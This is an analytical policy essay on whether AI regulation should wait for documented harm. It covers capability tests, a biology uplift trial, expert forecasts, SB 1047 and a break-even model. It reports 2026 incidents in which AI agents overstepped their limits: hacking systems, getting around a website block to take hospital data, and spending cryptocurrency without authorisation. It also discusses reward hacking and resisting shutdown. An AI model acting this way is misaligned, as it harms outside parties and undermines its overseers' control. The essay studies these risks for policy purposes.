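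Some harms have no recorded cases and no agreed explanation of how they would happen. The legal scholar Noam Kolt called such harms from AI "algorithmic black swans" in a 2024 article of that name. He argued that proposals such as the EU's AI Act mainly addressed immediate risks, and that developers have little incentive to prevent harms that fall on society at large. He wanted regulators to prepare for such events, as public health agencies should for pandemics. The name is imperfect because a black swan is supposed to be a surprise, and researchers have warned about engineered diseases and uncontrollable AI for years. Governments still have no reliable way to tell how likely these dangers are.

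Novel misuse, meaning harmful use of a technology in a way that has no precedent, can be studied partly as reactor accidents are, by breaking the event into the steps it requires. To make a biological weapon with an AI model's help, for example, a person would have to want one, get useful answers despite the safeguards, obtain materials and succeed in the laboratory. Researchers can study some of these steps separately, but they know much less about how many people would try. A fault tree, which maps the ways an event could happen, also includes only the methods that someone has thought of.

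Engineers are further from being able to calculate the risk of losing control of an AI model. A fault tree might start with a model taking an unauthorized action, then add a monitoring failure and a failed shutdown. Recent incidents give some idea of how often the first step happens. But a model skilled enough to break into a company's network might also be able to evade monitoring, so one cause could defeat several safeguards at once, as the tsunami did. Multiplying the separate probabilities could then greatly understate the danger.

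### What a capability test shows

Without a record of the harm, regulators have to rely on indirect evidence. The most common kind is a capability test, which measures whether a model can do something dangerous. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes tests of "precursor" skills a model would need to do serious damage, and simplified versions of tasks such as copying itself to other computers.

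Zero Energy, one of the most demanding of these tests, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a weakness for models to find, but AISI planted none in this one. The models started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems without help.

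*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs put its true success rate on the test network above about 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

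*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions. The network had automated defenses, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant them to approach in stages. The network was smaller and tidier than most real ones, with no cloud services and no employees using it.

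The result is strong evidence that these models can break into a fairly well-defended network by themselves. A regulator cannot tell from it how often the models would succeed against a real company with staff watching, or whether anyone could get the public versions to try. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

One successful run proves that a model has an ability, but a failed run may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time or poor tools. AISI noted that a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved even Astra's results.

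Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that early tests did not let it "rule out" that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold in its safety policy. That threshold covers models that can, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI treated this uncertainty as a reason for caution and stepped up testing of its safeguards and security. A regulator who bears the burden of proof usually cannot act on uncertainty in this way.

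### A trial with novices

Capability tests measure what a model can do by itself, but some kinds of misuse depend on what a person can do with a model's help, which a controlled trial can measure directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a modified one that researchers commonly use in laboratories.

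The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This is good evidence against assuming that a model that does well on written biology tests can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker.

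Only nine people in the trial finished the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had expected. They calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect, so its result is not evidence that AI made no difference. The formaldehyde studies in *Gulf South* had the same weakness.

The partial results suggest some benefit. Among people with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it. More people with AI also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. They calculated this estimate after seeing the data, so it deserves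 less weight than the main result.

The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. The laboratory was already equipped, so nobody had to obtain materials. But participants could work only during scheduled sessions, and most were undergraduates with no particular reason to persist. The models they used are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

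### The incidents of 2026

A precursor is an observed event or test result that resembles an early step towards a harm but is not the harm. Several AI companies disclosed possible precursors of loss of control in 2026. In July, OpenAI reported that one of its systems had hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company. Anthropic disclosed the first three of its four break-ins the same month (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*).

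In September OpenAI began publishing reports of cases in which its models had acted against their developers' wishes, starting with six in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By October 16 there were 19, most of them about events in May or June, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one case, after a government website blocked its request for data, a model got around the block and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. In another case, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet the testers had not given it.

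The best-known case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to the system's statistics portal, including files that were not public (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The agency that runs the portal did not learn of the breach until September. *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the agent used an internal model in training, without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

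Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 test runs by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. Unusually for an incident of this kind, its rate can be estimated, at about 21 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 11 to 35 percent. The rate applies only to that test, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the hacking safeguards.

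Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

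These events are real, which makes them better evidence than a simulation, but it is hard to say how close any of them came to a catastrophe. Since 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used fault trees to calculate how likely each serious malfunction at an American reactor was to lead to core damage. In the earlier example, a power cut in which one generator fails leaves a 2 percent chance of a meltdown, because only the other generator is left to prevent it. No one has a fault tree that would allow a comparable calculation for the Medicare breach.

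The count of incidents is hard to interpret. Most of OpenAI's incidents date from May and June, which might mean that its models behaved worse then or that the company searched those months more thoroughly. Some AI bills would require companies to report incidents, but reporting is still voluntary, so a company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will seem more dangerous than one that does neither.

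### Whether the incidents count as harm

People who disagree about whether AI has already caused documented harm often use different definitions. The table applies four of these definitions to three events from 2026.

| What counts as documented harm | Medicare breach | Cases in Anthropic's October report | Zero Energy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system did something to outsiders without their permission | Yes | Yes, in most cases | No, the company was fictional |
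| Someone suffered an injury or a measurable loss | Doubtful, since the main known effect is access to non-public files | Little or none, by Anthropic's account | No |
| Loss of control: a system acted outside its developer's control and nobody could readily correct it | Partly | Partly | No |
| A catastrophe | No | No | No |

Under the first definition, documented harm has already occurred, so a legislator who was waiting for it can stop waiting. The second definition leads to the most disagreement, because it is unclear whether a breach of privacy or the cost of an investigation counts as a loss. The stolen cryptocurrency would count, however small the payment. Under the last definition, the two sets of real events are at most precursors to harm.

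The Medicare breach meets only half of the definition of loss of control. The agent acted outside OpenAI's control, but the company could presumably have stopped it at once if anyone had been watching. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach for months. The breach was more a failure of supervision than a case of a system resisting correction, though that distinction may not matter to a person whose data an agent took.

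A skeptic could argue that some of the incidents are neither harms nor precursors to harm. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the testers had told Claude that it was attacking a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Claude was doing roughly what they had asked, to the wrong target, so these cases mostly show human error. The argument is much weaker for the hospital data case, where nobody had asked the model to get past a block and its reasoning included doubts about doing so. That case more closely resembles the first step in most accounts of loss of control.

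The evidence from these events would easily meet a legal standard requiring only that an AI system "may present" a risk, but not one requiring that a system has caused a death.

### Expert forecasts

When no one can measure a probability, agencies can ask experts for estimates, and break-even analysis often depends on them. The biology trial provided a rare chance to check such estimates. Before it began, experts and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They were wrong to expect AI to more than double the success rate, and they also misjudged how hard the tasks were.

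In hacking, by contrast, the experts have underestimated AI models. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said after the Zero Energy test that the institute had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer". The two errors are compatible, since people may have overestimated how much a model could help a beginner with physical work and underestimated how fast models would improve at computer work.

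Both sets of forecasts concerned questions that researchers could settle within about a year. Forecasts of the yearly chance of losing control of an AI system cannot be checked that quickly unless the chance is very high. A good record on short-term questions is some reason to trust a forecaster on this one, but the skill may not carry over. A survey shows whether informed people regard a danger as negligible, which may be enough to justify a rule that costs little, though not an expensive one.

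### Theoretical argument

Theory can identify a danger before anyone has seen any sign of it, as it did with CFCs. One of the main arguments about loss of control over AI is that a system with almost any goal would achieve less of that goal if someone switched it off. A capable enough system might therefore resist being switched off, even if nobody designed it to do so.

Developers often use automated graders to score a model's work and then adjust the model to earn higher scores. If the model cheats and the grader misses it, training rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, argued in September 2026 that this may explain the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's report on the hospital data fits this explanation, since an automated grader did not consistently flag the behavior and marked some of the answers as correct.

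An argument like Bengio's is useful because researchers can test it. They can reward undetected cheating in one set of models but not in another, then compare their behavior. They can also test the argument about switching systems off in simple settings, although a model that resists shutdown in a staged exercise might not resist it elsewhere.

Neither argument produces a probability. Molina and Rowland's theory was different because it rested on reaction rates that chemists could measure and use to forecast ozone loss. Theories about AI predict how things might go wrong but not how often. They are also easy to construct, and someone with a different view of how models work can argue just as neatly that better models will be easier to control. Theory is much stronger evidence when experiments have confirmed most of its steps, as with CFCs.

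### The evidence dilemma

Bengio also chaired the second International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred experts wrote for governments and published in February 2026. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

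Regulators can seldom get evidence that is both recent and realistic. The biology trial began in June 2025, and its results appeared nearly eight months later, in February 2026. A second trial that began then and took just as long would have produced results in October, about models that developers had already started to replace. A capability test takes days or weeks, so its results are more current, but it leaves out the people who would use the model.

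The dilemma is mildest for rules that produce evidence, such as a duty to test models or report incidents. If the danger turns out to be small, such a rule will have cost some money and helped show that. A limit on what companies may build or release is harder to justify with little evidence, because it could deprive people of a useful product for no benefit.

Waiting also produces better evidence about some harms than about others. If chatbots are giving dangerous medical advice, another two years will produce more cases and a better estimate of the rate. For loss of control, the same wait might produce only more incidents like those of 2026, involving models that are already out of date, and people could still disagree about whether those incidents were harm.

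## The arguments for and against waiting for documented harm

The case for waiting until a new technology has shown itself to be dangerous has four premises:

1. Rules that legislators write before anyone has seen the danger rest on guesses.
2. Wrong rules are costly, and legislatures are slow to repeal them.
3. If the danger is real, evidence of it will arrive before a catastrophe does.
4. Once the evidence arrives, government can act quickly.

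The concern that early rules would be expensive and based on guesswork is a reason to hesitate, but it does not show that waiting is safer. That depends on when evidence becomes available and how government responds to it.

The policy writer Dean Ball made most of this case in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He was opposing SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor later vetoed. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

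Ball pointed out that AI research had stalled before and might stall again. If the danger became clear, he argued, legislators could write a bill to fit it, and Congress would be more likely than California to write one. He had hunches about where AI was going, but did not think anyone's hunches could justify an expensive policy.

Supporters of the bill replied that clear evidence would come too late. Ball answered that this could be true only if three things happened together. Models would have to leap from almost harmless to capable of a catastrophe, meaning something like $500 million in damage. Those models would have to be out of control, for example because a company supervised its system badly or published the model for anyone to download. And governments would have to remain indifferent throughout, probably for 6 to 18 months. Ball thought the last two conditions unlikely but found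 the leap believable, since a model that learned to hack might quickly find valuable, poorly defended targets.

Ball would have accepted proof that a model could cause a catastrophe, without waiting for casualties, which is more reasonable than requiring documented harm. Some of that proof has since emerged, for example in AISI's Zero Energy test, and it came before any catastrophe, as Ball expected. But one model failed completely and the next succeeded completely, which, at least in a test, was the kind of sudden leap that worried his critics.

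### Probabilities that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that the probability estimates used to support the most ambitious AI proposals are guesses. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they contrast human extinction caused by AI with dangers that experts can measure. Insurers predict car accidents from past accidents. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an enormous asteroid strike, which nobody has observed, because thousands of small strikes show how frequency falls with size. Extinction caused by AI resembles nothing on record, and no one has a reliable theory of how likely it is.

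That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent. The median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38 percent, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero.

A forecaster's good record is little help in choosing between estimates of small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving any event less than a 1 percent chance. They calculate that, under one standard scoring method, exposing this fault would take about a hundred million forecasts. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

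Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied that governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities. When a new technology carries a serious chance of catastrophe, he would choose the policy with the least bad worst case. He is right that an imprecise risk can justify a rule. He is less convincing when he tries to defend the estimates by multiplying the chances of separate steps towards extinction, using invasive species as a guide to one of them. He also relies on a survey in which most AI experts put the risk at 10 percent or more. The median expert in the tournament put it at 3 percent, so the survey mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

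However, as a reader commented beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the uncertainty applies to low estimates as well as high ones. If nobody can show that the risk is 10 percent, nobody can show that it is one in a million either. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely, which is the kind of forecast they criticize. Their answer is that the burden of proof belongs to people who want to limit freedom. That is a respectable political principle for deciding who loses when the evidence is insufficient, but it does not reduce the danger.

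### The risks of regulating

A government that regulates early may also create new dangers. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, examined a strong version of the precautionary principle, under which a government must regulate any plausible risk even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He called it "paralyzing" because regulation can create risks too, so the principle would rule out the regulation as well as the product. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, slow drug approval can keep patients from treatments they need, and asbestos can be replaced with hazardous substitutes.

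In a later essay, *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety.

This objection supports waiting less than it first appears to, because Sunstein is criticizing people who count the dangers on only one side. A legislator who demands documented harm from AI but accepts predictions of lost innovation is doing the same thing. Sunstein endorsed a weaker principle under which a lack of decisive evidence does not rule out regulation, and he criticized private groups for demanding "unambiguous evidence of harm, which no rational society requires". He preferred to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls.

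In his later essay on catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, he asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would give up to avoid it. He considers strong protection reasonable when it would be imprudent to "wait and learn", but he has no formula for deciding when that is.

Britain's red flag law shows how much harm a bad rule can do. In 1865 Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles per hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. Legislators were thinking of steam engines weighing twelve tons or more, but by the 1890s the speed limits were holding back cars of about one ton. Parliament did not lift them until 1896. Some commentators blame the law for Britain losing its early lead in making cars.

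But Parliament had heard about fatal accidents before it acted, and railway and carriage companies wanted limits on a competitor. Members could tell from the accidents that heavy steam engines were dangerous, but not how quickly lighter vehicles would replace them, so an expiry date would have helped more than a higher standard of proof. Rules that restrain regulators can also outlive their usefulness. Congress, for example, took 25 years after the asbestos ruling to remove the least-burdensome requirement.

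### Who produces the evidence

Ball expected policy to change when evidence of danger appeared. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments will see only a biased selection of that evidence. Companies know the most about their own systems and decide what to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about recording dangers, because an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help someone suing the company.

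Researchers outside the companies are often not fully independent either. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study that found 88 percent of AI faculty at several prestigious universities had received funding from big technology companies or worked for them.

Casper and colleagues think that calls for more evidence can be a delaying tactic. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper by Fred Singer that called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. They print both beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress about SB 1047 and invite readers to guess who said what. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regret his part in the company's campaign and wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction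 and delay."

The similar wording proves little, since a person who honestly thought the evidence was thin would sound much the same. By 1965 smoking had already killed a great many people, and the tobacco industry was disputing harm that doctors had documented, whereas AI companies have no past catastrophe to deny. Hiscott acknowledges that some AI company leaders talk openly about the dangers, though possibly to influence their own regulation. Bias can also exaggerate a risk. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting, which would push up estimates of the risk.

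Tobacco is better evidence that documented harm does not end an argument if opponents can always ask for stronger documentation. A legislator who prefers to wait should therefore say beforehand what evidence would be enough. It also matters who holds that evidence. Metabolife, for example, held injury reports that it did not disclose.

### Whether government can act in time

David Collingridge described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Governments can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet tell what needs changing. By the time they can, "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people adjust their behavior to the technology, and groups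 with an interest in keeping it then resist control.

Collingridge's dilemma does not favor either side. Ball relies on the point that regulators know too little when they act early, while his critics rely on the point that regulators have too little power when they act late. Collingridge's remedy was to make choices that people could correct later. The use of CFC sprays was easy to correct even after they became popular, because other sprays were cheaper. The release of an AI model is much harder to correct once thousands of people have downloaded it, since no government can collect all the copies.

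Ball cited the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments took control of much of daily life within weeks, as evidence that they can move quickly. He added that when the federal government feels threatened, "it tends to lash out aggressively". This argument for waiting is hard to reconcile with his worry about badly designed rules, because legislators write emergency laws when they have the least time to think. Governments also moved quickly only once the virus was spreading, and their response did not prevent a large number of deaths.

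Transformer, an AI policy publication, warns that passing ordinary legislation might take 24 months after a model first shows a dangerous ability. Developers replace their models every few months, so the law could come several model generations too late.

Somebody also has to notice the warning. Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* records a debate in which Ball said he doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed likely to threaten the US government. But a model can do damage before its release, and its developer may not notice, as the Medicare breach showed.

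### Steamboats and meat

Boiler and food regulation are the best historical examples for people who favor waiting for documented harm. American steamboats had been in commercial service for about thirty years when all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati in April 1838, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that year. It required inspections but let each inspector decide what was safe.

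In July 1852 the steamboat *Henry Clay* caught fire while racing another boat down the Hudson, and at least seventy people died. Congress passed a stronger law 33 days later. It specified boiler materials and required pressure tests and licenses for engineers, but it left inspections to local officials. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, which was overloaded and had a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress did not set up a national inspection service until 1871.

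Legislators learned from these accidents, and the 1852 law is good evidence that Congress can act fast. But Congress needed three laws and 33 years to build a system that worked.

The evidence that moved Congress to regulate food was mostly about how companies behaved. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and in 1906 Congress passed laws on meat inspection and on the labeling of food and drugs. Congress did not require companies to test their medicines until 1938, after the antibiotic poisonings.

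Waiting was tolerable for the country in these cases, though not for the victims, because each disaster was limited and left everyone else able to respond. A boiler explosion was obvious, engineers could often work out its cause, and owners could then fit safer boilers to the remaining boats. To be a good warning, a harm must also appear quickly. Asbestos killed people one at a time too, but it took decades, and millions more had breathed the dust before the first victims fell ill.

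Some AI harms can be identified and corrected after they occur. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, doctors can often trace the resulting injury to it, and the developer can change the model. A catastrophic loss of control might not allow either, because the system could hide what it was doing and the first disaster could be too large for people to recover from.

### Regulating for information first

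Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

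They propose 15 goals of this kind. Developers would register their most capable models, assess the models' risks, let outsiders do the same, and report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully met nine of the goals and that the United States had fully met one by setting up a government AI safety institute.

Companies might object that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that if it does, legislators will have found it persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work. That is a good answer, but their distinction between process and substance is not always clear. For example, a compulsory risk assessment that takes six months delays a product much as a temporary ban would. The design of reporting rules also matters. An AI law that required companies to report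 alarming test results but not to run tests would give them a reason not to test, as the original Toxic Substances Control Act did.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan, took a middle position in *Science* in July 2025. They argued that AI policy should be guided by evidence and should also speed up its production. Several of them had co-written an article a year earlier that set vaguer goals, and Casper and colleagues criticized it for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. The *Science* article makes specific recommendations and lists its authors' outside roles.

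The group wants governments to encourage testing before release, require major developers to disclose their safety practices publicly, and track harms after release. It would also legally protect outside researchers who test a model's safeguards in good faith, since companies can now ban them for breaking the terms of service. Some of its recommendations, such as better software security and more attention to suppliers of biological materials, would be useful whether or not AI proves dangerous.

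Bommasani's group agrees with the advocates of waiting that policymakers should ask for credible evidence and focus on "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. It agrees with Casper and colleagues that governments should not sit idle in the meantime, and that industries have used calls for evidence to justify inaction. It does not settle how much evidence should justify a restriction. It suggests plans that state in advance which findings would lead to which responses, but leaves the details to future work.

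Transformer gives an example from Holden Karnofsky, one of the people who developed the idea. If a model could replace an expert adviser on making biological weapons, its developer could release it only after making sure that even a determined user could not get that advice. People who disagree about when such a model will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. If the plan is already law, a government also avoids most of the two-year delay. But someone still has to choose the right tests, and the plan won't cover a danger that nobody thought to list.

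More recent writing shares some of these elements. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues for avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to respond. Ball now makes exceptions for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, because he thinks they would help in almost any future.

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, is warier of general AI rules. He asks where a risk arises and whether the proposed rule targets that point. AEI's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* similarly recommends rules for particular uses rather than general ones, and ways to redress harm when it occurs. These approaches make sense for a faulty hiring tool, whose victims can sue. They are less suited to loss of control, where the danger may come from the model itself whatever its use, and compensation after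 a catastrophe might be impossible.

### A simple model of waiting

Take the earlier example of an AI safety rule that costs $1 billion and avoids an expected loss of $1.25 billion. Acting now brings an expected net gain of $250 million. Suppose that the government waits instead and imposes the rule only if it gets a warning. Let *w* be the share of cases in which a usable warning would come before the harm. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of *w* × $1.25 billion, so it is better than acting now if

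*w* × 1.25 > 1.25 − 1, or *w* > 0.20.

A usable warning must therefore precede the harm more than 20 percent of the time. If the avoidable loss is ten times larger, the condition becomes

*w* × 12.5 > 12.5 − 1, or *w* > 0.92.

The calculation favors waiting because it assumes that officials recognize every warning and act on it immediately, and that acting late works as well as acting early. It also favors waiting by ignoring the cost of the rule after a warning, which is reasonable only if warnings and false alarms are rare. However, it favors acting now by assuming that legislators can write as good a rule today as they could after a warning. The table shows how often a usable warning would have to come first under different assumptions.

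| Assumption | Avoidable loss of $1.25 billion | Avoidable loss of $12.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| As above | More than 20% | More than 92% |
| Officials miss a quarter of the warnings or act on them too late | More than 27% | Acting now is always better |
| A rule written now works only 60% as well as one written after a warning | Waiting is always better | More than 52% |

Ball's three conditions can be used to estimate how often no usable warning would come. If each had an even chance and they were independent, all three would hold one time in eight, and a usable warning would come first 87.5 percent of the time. That is more than enough for the smaller loss but not enough for the larger one. The figure is also too high, because the expected loss already assumes that a model gets out of control. Counting only the sudden leap and the slow government gives 75 percent. Even that may be too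 high, since a government has less time to respond if the leap is sudden.

In the model, rules that produce information can also be worth having while a government waits. Suppose a reporting requirement costs $50 million and raises the share of harms with a usable warning from 50 to 60 percent. With the smaller loss, it avoids a further $125 million in expected damage, even if legislators restrict nothing until a warning comes.

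The premises about guesswork and damaging mistakes can change the required figure a great deal. But if the possible loss is large, the dispute depends mostly on whether a failure that people can recover from will come first and serve as a warning. This may be why an interviewer for 80,000 Hours told Ball that the best single predictor of someone's views on AI governance is often how plausible they find loss of control. People who expect AI to fail as steamboats did, in visible and limited ways, have good reason to hold off on restrictions and learn from the failures. If people might not recover from the first unmistakable failure, a government has to act on weaker evidence than documented harm.

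The incidents of 2026 were warnings that caused only recoverable harm, which supports the case for waiting. But waiting works only if someone acts on the warnings. A legislator who dismisses these incidents as too minor to count is relying on a clearer warning that may never come.

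## State AI bills and the demand for empirical evidence

In 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI models. The incidents of 2026 had not yet happened, so legislators relied on expert forecasts and early test results. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for a law based on "empirical evidence and science", but he did not say how much evidence would be enough. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that make developers produce much of that evidence themselves.

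### What would have triggered SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did the same. The definition included other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

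The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train, along with costly modifications of them. The table shows what would have triggered each main duty.

| Duty or penalty | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol | A plan to train a model above the size and cost limits |
| Test whether the model could cause critical harm, and take reasonable care to add safeguards | A plan to release the model, or to use it for more than training and testing |
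| Keep the model off the market | An "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm |
| Notify the attorney general within 72 hours | An incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, even if nobody is hurt |
| Pay up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation | A violation that injures someone, damages or steals property, or imminently threatens public safety |

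Most of these duties required no evidence of danger because they depended only on a model's size and cost. The ban on release did depend on danger, but the developer made the first judgment and needed no permission from the state. If the attorney general disagreed, he could sue to block the model before it hurt anyone, but he would have had to persuade the court that the risk was unreasonable, a term that the bill, like the Toxic Substances Control Act, left undefined.

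The large penalties came closest to a documented-harm standard, because they would have applied only if a violation had caused damage or was about to. A developer that had used $200 million worth of computing to train a model could have faced a first penalty of up to $20 million.

### The objection that there was little evidence

On August 7, 2024, Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the U.S. House science committee, wrote to Wiener that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She contrasted this "hypothetical" danger with "demonstrable" ones, such as discrimination and misinformation, which were already hurting people.

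Lofgren cited a paper led by Sayash Kapoor on AI models that anyone can download. Kapoor's group had concluded that there was too little research to show how much risk these models add beyond that of existing tools. That uncertainty, like the uncertainty in forecasts of extinction, does not show that the risk is small.

She also argued that no standardized test could yet reliably show whether a model was able to cause critical harm, although a developer's liability would depend on the answer. This objection is stronger, because even if the danger were certain, a company could not comply with a safety rule without a way to tell whether its product was safe.

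Lofgren and seven other House members from California took their concerns to Newsom on August 15. The legislature then amended the bill, but Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the State Assembly that it still lacked a "sound evidentiary basis". They preferred federal controls on the physical materials needed to make weapons, and state laws against misuse that was already common, such as scams. However, they welcomed a new requirement for public reporting because it would reveal more about the models' "true risks". They therefore accepted that the state could demand information before it had proof of harm.

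In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) called the risks "well-documented" and said that developers acknowledged them. He listed nine other bills on more immediate harms such as deepfakes. On the lack of tests, he pointed to draft federal guidance and warned that if legislators waited for complete standards, "the result will be to never enact any legislation at all."

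"Well-documented" was an overstatement, because Wiener's evidence showed expert concern and improving model abilities but no injury. It included a biologist's prediction that models would soon be able to create new pathogens, and statements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models might help people make weapons.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) made a more careful case for the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They admitted that the "exact nature and timing" of the risks were uncertain but considered them "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing and basic precautions. In 1988, Judge Wald had accepted a similar argument for chemical tests. It is less clear that this much evidence would justify keeping a model off the market.

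### The governor's two objections

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of September 29, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of how people used it. Those objections concerned which models the bill covered, and would have applied however strong the evidence of danger was.

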